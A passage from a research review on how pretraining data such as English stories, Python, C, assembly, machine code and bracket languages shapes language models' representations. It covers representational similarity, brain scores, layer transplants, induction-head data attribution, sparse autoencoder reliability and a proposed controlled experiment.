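High agreement can also come from a very simple representation. The machine code models agree almost as well as the TinyStories models, but their representations have only about three effective dimensions. Their corpus contains only 1% of the distinct words in the test sentences, so training lowers the output scores of nearly all English tokens. Because these models use the same matrix for output scores and token embeddings, this may also give those tokens similar embeddings. If so, the representations would barely differ between words and would mostly reflect a few simple features, such as position, that are likely to be similar across models.

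More dimensions don't necessarily make a model better, either. The Python models have 41 dimensions on English sentences and the TinyStories models have 26, yet the Python model is much worse at telling grammatical English sentences from ungrammatical ones. On BLiMP, which tests this with pairs of sentences, the Python model chose correctly 53% of the time and the TinyStories model 64%, where guessing gives 50%.

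### Moving layers between models

Parra also tried to identify which parts of the TinyStories models explained their better match with brain data. The brain score is the correlation between recorded brain responses and predictions from the models' hidden states on held-out sentences. It averaged 0.12 for the TinyStories models, 0.07 for the code models and 0.06 for the untrained ones. The difference between English and code appeared in only two of the four sets of brain data.

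In the transplant experiment, Parra replaced the first layers of a code model with those of a TinyStories model and measured the brain score after the tenth layer. With all 12 layers replaced but the code model's embeddings kept, the score stayed near 0.07 for the Python, C and machine code models and fell to −0.01 for the assembly model. When Parra also copied the token and position embeddings, replacing four layers was enough to reach the TinyStories model's score of 0.114.

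This doesn't show that the embeddings contain what matters. Training shapes the embeddings and the layers together, so the layers come to depend on the direction of each token's embedding, and another model's embeddings may use different directions. A useful control would be a transplant between two TinyStories models trained with different seeds, which might fail for the same reason. Researchers can also train a small translation step between the embeddings and the layers, but Parra didn't use one.

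The other intervention partly avoids this problem because the model can adapt. Parra froze all the layers of each code model and trained only its token embeddings, either on TinyStories or on more of the model's own corpus. Training on TinyStories raised the average brain score by 0.028, while training on more of the model's own corpus raised it by 0.002. Part of the code models' disadvantage on English sentences therefore comes from their token embeddings, not only from their layers. However, the English-trained embeddings didn't close the whole gap, and the experiment used only one model per corpus.

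### What else differed?

All five groups of models trained on the same number of tokens, but the corpora differed in size. Training covered the Python data 6.8 times, TinyStories 1.2 times, C once, machine code 0.61 times and assembly 0.35 times. The C and assembly corpora contain the same programs, but the functions take almost three times as many tokens in assembly, so the assembly models trained on only about a third of the functions that the C models did.

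The Python data were also highly repetitive. About 64% of the files were exact duplicates, and 73% of Parra's validation documents also appeared in the training data. Python's distinct geometry could come from repetition as much as from the language. Repetition is a smaller problem for C, assembly and machine code, but the number of functions seen in training still varies.

The largest limitation for questions about code is that the test inputs are English sentences, which contain no loops, declarations or nested lists. A model trained on C might track braces well even if its hidden states have a strange geometry on stories. Even with programs as inputs, CKA wouldn't show which structures a model represents. If bracket depth accounts for 1% of the variance in the hidden states, the CKA between two models can be nearly the same whether or not both represent it. This is a realistic possibility,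 because the AST-Probe worked best with a small part of CodeBERT's 768 dimensions.

These models, like Song and Zhong's model trained only on addition, are good evidence that training data can change a representation's geometry. They don't establish whether models trained on C represent nesting better than those trained on assembly.

### More code, less text

In *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024) varied the share of code in the training data while keeping the model fixed. They trained models with 374 million parameters, using five seeds per mixture. These models all used the same training objective, whereas BERT and CodeBERT used different ones.

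Adding code to a fixed budget means removing text, so a change in the model's performance could come from the added code or the missing text. Petty and colleagues therefore used two designs. In the first, every model trained on 132 billion tokens, and the share of code varied across models from 0% to 90%. In the second, every model trained on 132 billion tokens of text plus up to 132 billion tokens of code. They compared the models in the second design with models trained on the same total number of tokens, all of them text.

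After fine-tuning, the models had to convert English sentences into a logical notation with nested brackets, such as `eat(agent = hedgehog, theme = *cake)`. Accuracy on sentences with familiar structures in new positions rose with the share of code. With the total amount of data fixed, the fitted line predicts a gain of about 15 percentage points from no code to all code. The predicted gain in the other design is about 17 points. Code made models worse at turning active English sentences into passive ones.

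The models trained on more code generally didn't produce balanced brackets more often, though one would expect code to help with that. The predicted gain was above one point in only one comparison, where it was about five points. Petty and colleagues conclude that code improved how the models assigned arguments, such as who ate what. The study measured only outputs, so it can't show whether the hidden states changed in the same way.

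Training on code also seems to help models track changes over time, as they must to follow a program's variables. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) trained 4.2-billion-parameter models with Python in place of some of the web text, again using five seeds. Up to 50% Python left performance on English tasks about the same and greatly improved results on bAbI, a set of short stories with questions about the state of things in them. The gains were less clear with a different web corpus, which probably already contained code.

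*Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) tested a similar skill by giving models a description of what several boxes contain and a series of operations on them. Code-trained versions of Llama 2 did clearly better than the originals at 13 and 70 billion parameters, but only slightly better at 7 billion. This is weaker evidence for an effect of code, because the code versions also had more training. Neither study shows whether the models use the same parts to track variables and the contents of boxes.

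The effects also depend on the rest of the mixture. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) compared mixtures with 25%, 35% and 45% code and found that more code helped on some benchmarks and hurt on others, even within the same category.

Rubin (2026), in *Conditional Transfer from Controlled Pretraining Mixtures to Code*, shows this within code models. Each model's corpus was 70% ordinary Python, and only the remaining 30% varied. In the main comparison, that part combined programming exercises with synthetic tasks such as searching, planning and updating a state. After the same fine-tuning, the models had 20 attempts at each of 164 Python problems:

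| Varied part of the corpus | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Synthetic tasks only | 15.9% |
| 75% synthetic tasks, 25% exercises | 18.9% |
| Half and half | 20.7% |
| 25% synthetic tasks, 75% exercises | 22.6% |
| Exercises only | 19.5% |
| Neither, all ordinary Python | 16.5% |

The model trained on the best mixture solved 37 problems and the one trained on the exercises alone solved 32, so the lead is small. Rubin's error bars account for the choice of problems but not for chance differences between training runs. The exercises also had an advantage because the fine-tuning used the same collection of exercises.

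Training more on a structure doesn't always have a measurable effect, even on how well a model learns that structure. Rubin also trained models on 15 standard tasks, including completing brackets, tracing variables and copying sequences. More training on a task clearly made the model's loss on it fall faster for only four of the tasks, or two after a correction for testing many tasks. For copying, the amount of training on the task explained 2% of the variation. Adding nested lists to a corpus might therefore do little for a model that already learns nesting from ordinary code.

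### Learning brackets first

Artificial languages let researchers control exactly what structure a corpus contains. *Injecting structural hints* (2023) trained GPT-2-sized models on data with a single formal structure, then on English, Japanese or Basque, to see how the structure affected later learning.

In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 160 million parameters on brackets before English. The best bracket language required every bracket to close but allowed pairs to cross, as in `([{])}`. After the bracket training, they identified the half of the attention heads that mattered most for predicting brackets. They then trained the whole model on English and afterwards switched off the other half of the heads by fixing each one at its average output.

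The model predicted English and judged grammar better with only the heads it had used for brackets than with a random selection of the same size. It did poorly with only the other half of its heads. An early corpus can therefore affect which heads a model relies on after training on a different one. The test doesn't show that these heads still track nesting, since their function may have changed while they remained important.

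Hu and colleagues believe that bracket training teaches structure that helps with grammar. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) found clearer gains in recall than in grammar in models of up to 7 billion parameters. Bracket training improved recall of a list from earlier in the text in all 12 combinations of model size and corpus, and in seven of them the improvement was larger than its fluctuation between checkpoints. For grammar scores, the improvement was larger than its fluctuation in only one combination. Training on a grid of cells that changes by a fixed rule worked about as well as training on brackets, although the grid has no nesting. Both require the model to look up particular earlier positions, which may be the skill that carries over.

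The benefit fell from 1.9 points to 0.2 when the later corpus contained only code and mathematics. The benchmarks tested reading, science and everyday reasoning in English, where a model trained without web text has little chance to show an improvement, so the drop is weak evidence that code already teaches whatever brackets teach.

A short warm-up before training on code helps. *Procedural Pretraining* (Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) first trained models on simple operations, such as removing duplicates from a list or merging two lists. After about 2 million tokens of this, a model needed a third less data to reach the usual loss on CodeParrot, a Python corpus.

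They also copied only some of the warmed-up weights and reset the rest to random values. Copying the attention layers worked best for Java without documentation, and copying the MLPs worked best for English. For CodeParrot, which mixes code with documentation, copying both worked best. This suggests that learning code depends more on moving information between tokens than learning English does. However, the experiment only tests which weights are a useful starting point, so it doesn't show where the finished model represents syntax.

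Removing duplicates helped in Jiang and colleagues' experiments but lowered benchmark scores by 7.2 points in Yamaguchi and colleagues' experiments. The amount of warm-up may explain the difference, since Yamaguchi and colleagues used roughly a billion tokens, hundreds of times as many as Jiang and colleagues.

### Which examples build an attention head?

Induction heads provide the most direct evidence on how a corpus affects a particular mechanism. If a text contains `width =` and `width` appears again later, an induction head makes `=` more likely as the next token. The docstring circuit uses similar matching.

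Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, estimated how much each training example contributed to such a head in Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters. They calculated

$$I(z) = -\nabla_{\theta}L(z)^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla_{\theta}f$$

where $\theta$ contains only the head's weights, $L(z)$ is the model's loss on example $z$, and $f$ measures how well the head does its job. $H$ describes how the loss curves as the weights change. A large positive $I(z)$ means that giving the example more weight in training should strengthen the head.

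They then retrained the models with the same settings and data order but changed up to 10% of the examples during the period when the heads form. Removing the most influential examples made the heads form later, and repeating them made the heads form sooner. Removing or repeating random examples had almost no effect. Many of the influential examples were repetitive, including XML, LaTeX, database rows and code.

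The induction heads ended up about equally strong in all versions. They began to form even when the researchers ignored a random 95% of the examples. The choice of data therefore mainly changed how quickly the heads appeared, at least for changes of this size. Induction heads help with almost any text, but a mechanism for something rarer, such as Python's list comprehensions, may depend much more on particular examples.

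Two models trained on different corpora may differ after 500 million tokens only because one has learned a mechanism sooner, so researchers need to compare them at several points in training.

### Changing the instrument instead of the model

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) also complicate the comparison, because they have their own training data. One SAE may find a feature for nested loops and another may not, even when both were trained on activations from the same language model.

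*Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) compared SAEs trained on different text for Pythia-70M. One used 100 million tokens from RedPajama, and another used 8.2 billion from the Pile. The study suggests that the choice of data may explain the differences between their features. But the SAEs also differed in the amount of data, the length of the texts and the number of features active at once, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the choice of text.

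Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can learn different features even when trained on the same data. When Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random seed for an SAE with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, just 30% of the features matched (*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*). *FaithfulSAE* (2025) suggests one possible reason, that the pressure to keep few features active can suppress some of them at random.

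Training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on more data helps, but good reconstruction doesn't show that it has had enough. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that SAEs can work well after relatively little training, but their individual features become reproducible only with much more. To compare a code model with a text model, researchers should therefore train several SAEs on each, using the same large set of inputs. A difference between the models counts as evidence only if it is larger than the differences between SAEs trained on the same model.

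### A direct test

An experiment that combined Parra's repeated training runs with probes for code structure would answer the question. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) used a design for natural language that could be adapted to code. It trained GPT-2-style models on data that was between 20% and 90% English, using a tokenizer trained on equal amounts of five languages, and compared the models' internal representations.

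For code, the corpora could change one kind of structure at a time:

| Training corpus | What a comparison with ordinary Python would test |
|---|---|
| English text | whether code is needed at all |
| Python with the tokens of each function shuffled | whether structure matters beyond vocabulary |
| Python without nested lists | whether a model learns nesting from other constructs |
| Python with many long, deeply nested lists | whether a model stops averaging over brackets |

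The last corpus would test the suggestion that Gao and colleagues' sparse model counts brackets by averaging because its training data contained mostly short lists.

To isolate the effect of the corpus, researchers would train models with the same architecture, objective and tokenizer on different corpora, with duplicate files removed and at least five random seeds per corpus. They would then give every model the same new programs, with random variable names, and train probes at each layer for bracket depth, tree structure, types and variable roles. Probing untrained models would show how much a probe can recover from the tokens alone. Ablation would test whether the models use the information the probes recover. Repeating the training with an infilling objective would separate the effect of the corpus from that of the objective.

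Researchers comparing programming languages must also choose whether to match the corpora by number of tokens or by number of functions. They cannot match both, because the same functions take up more tokens in assembly than in C. The solution, as in Petty and colleagues' study, is to run the experiment both ways.

This experiment is feasible at a small scale. Parra reports that a run of 500 million tokens took 10 to 11 hours on one A40 graphics card, so 25 models would need about 260 hours, plus time for tokenization and probing. Small models may learn fewer structures than Qwen2.5-Coder or DeepSeek-Coder, but researchers could train larger models on the two most informative corpora.
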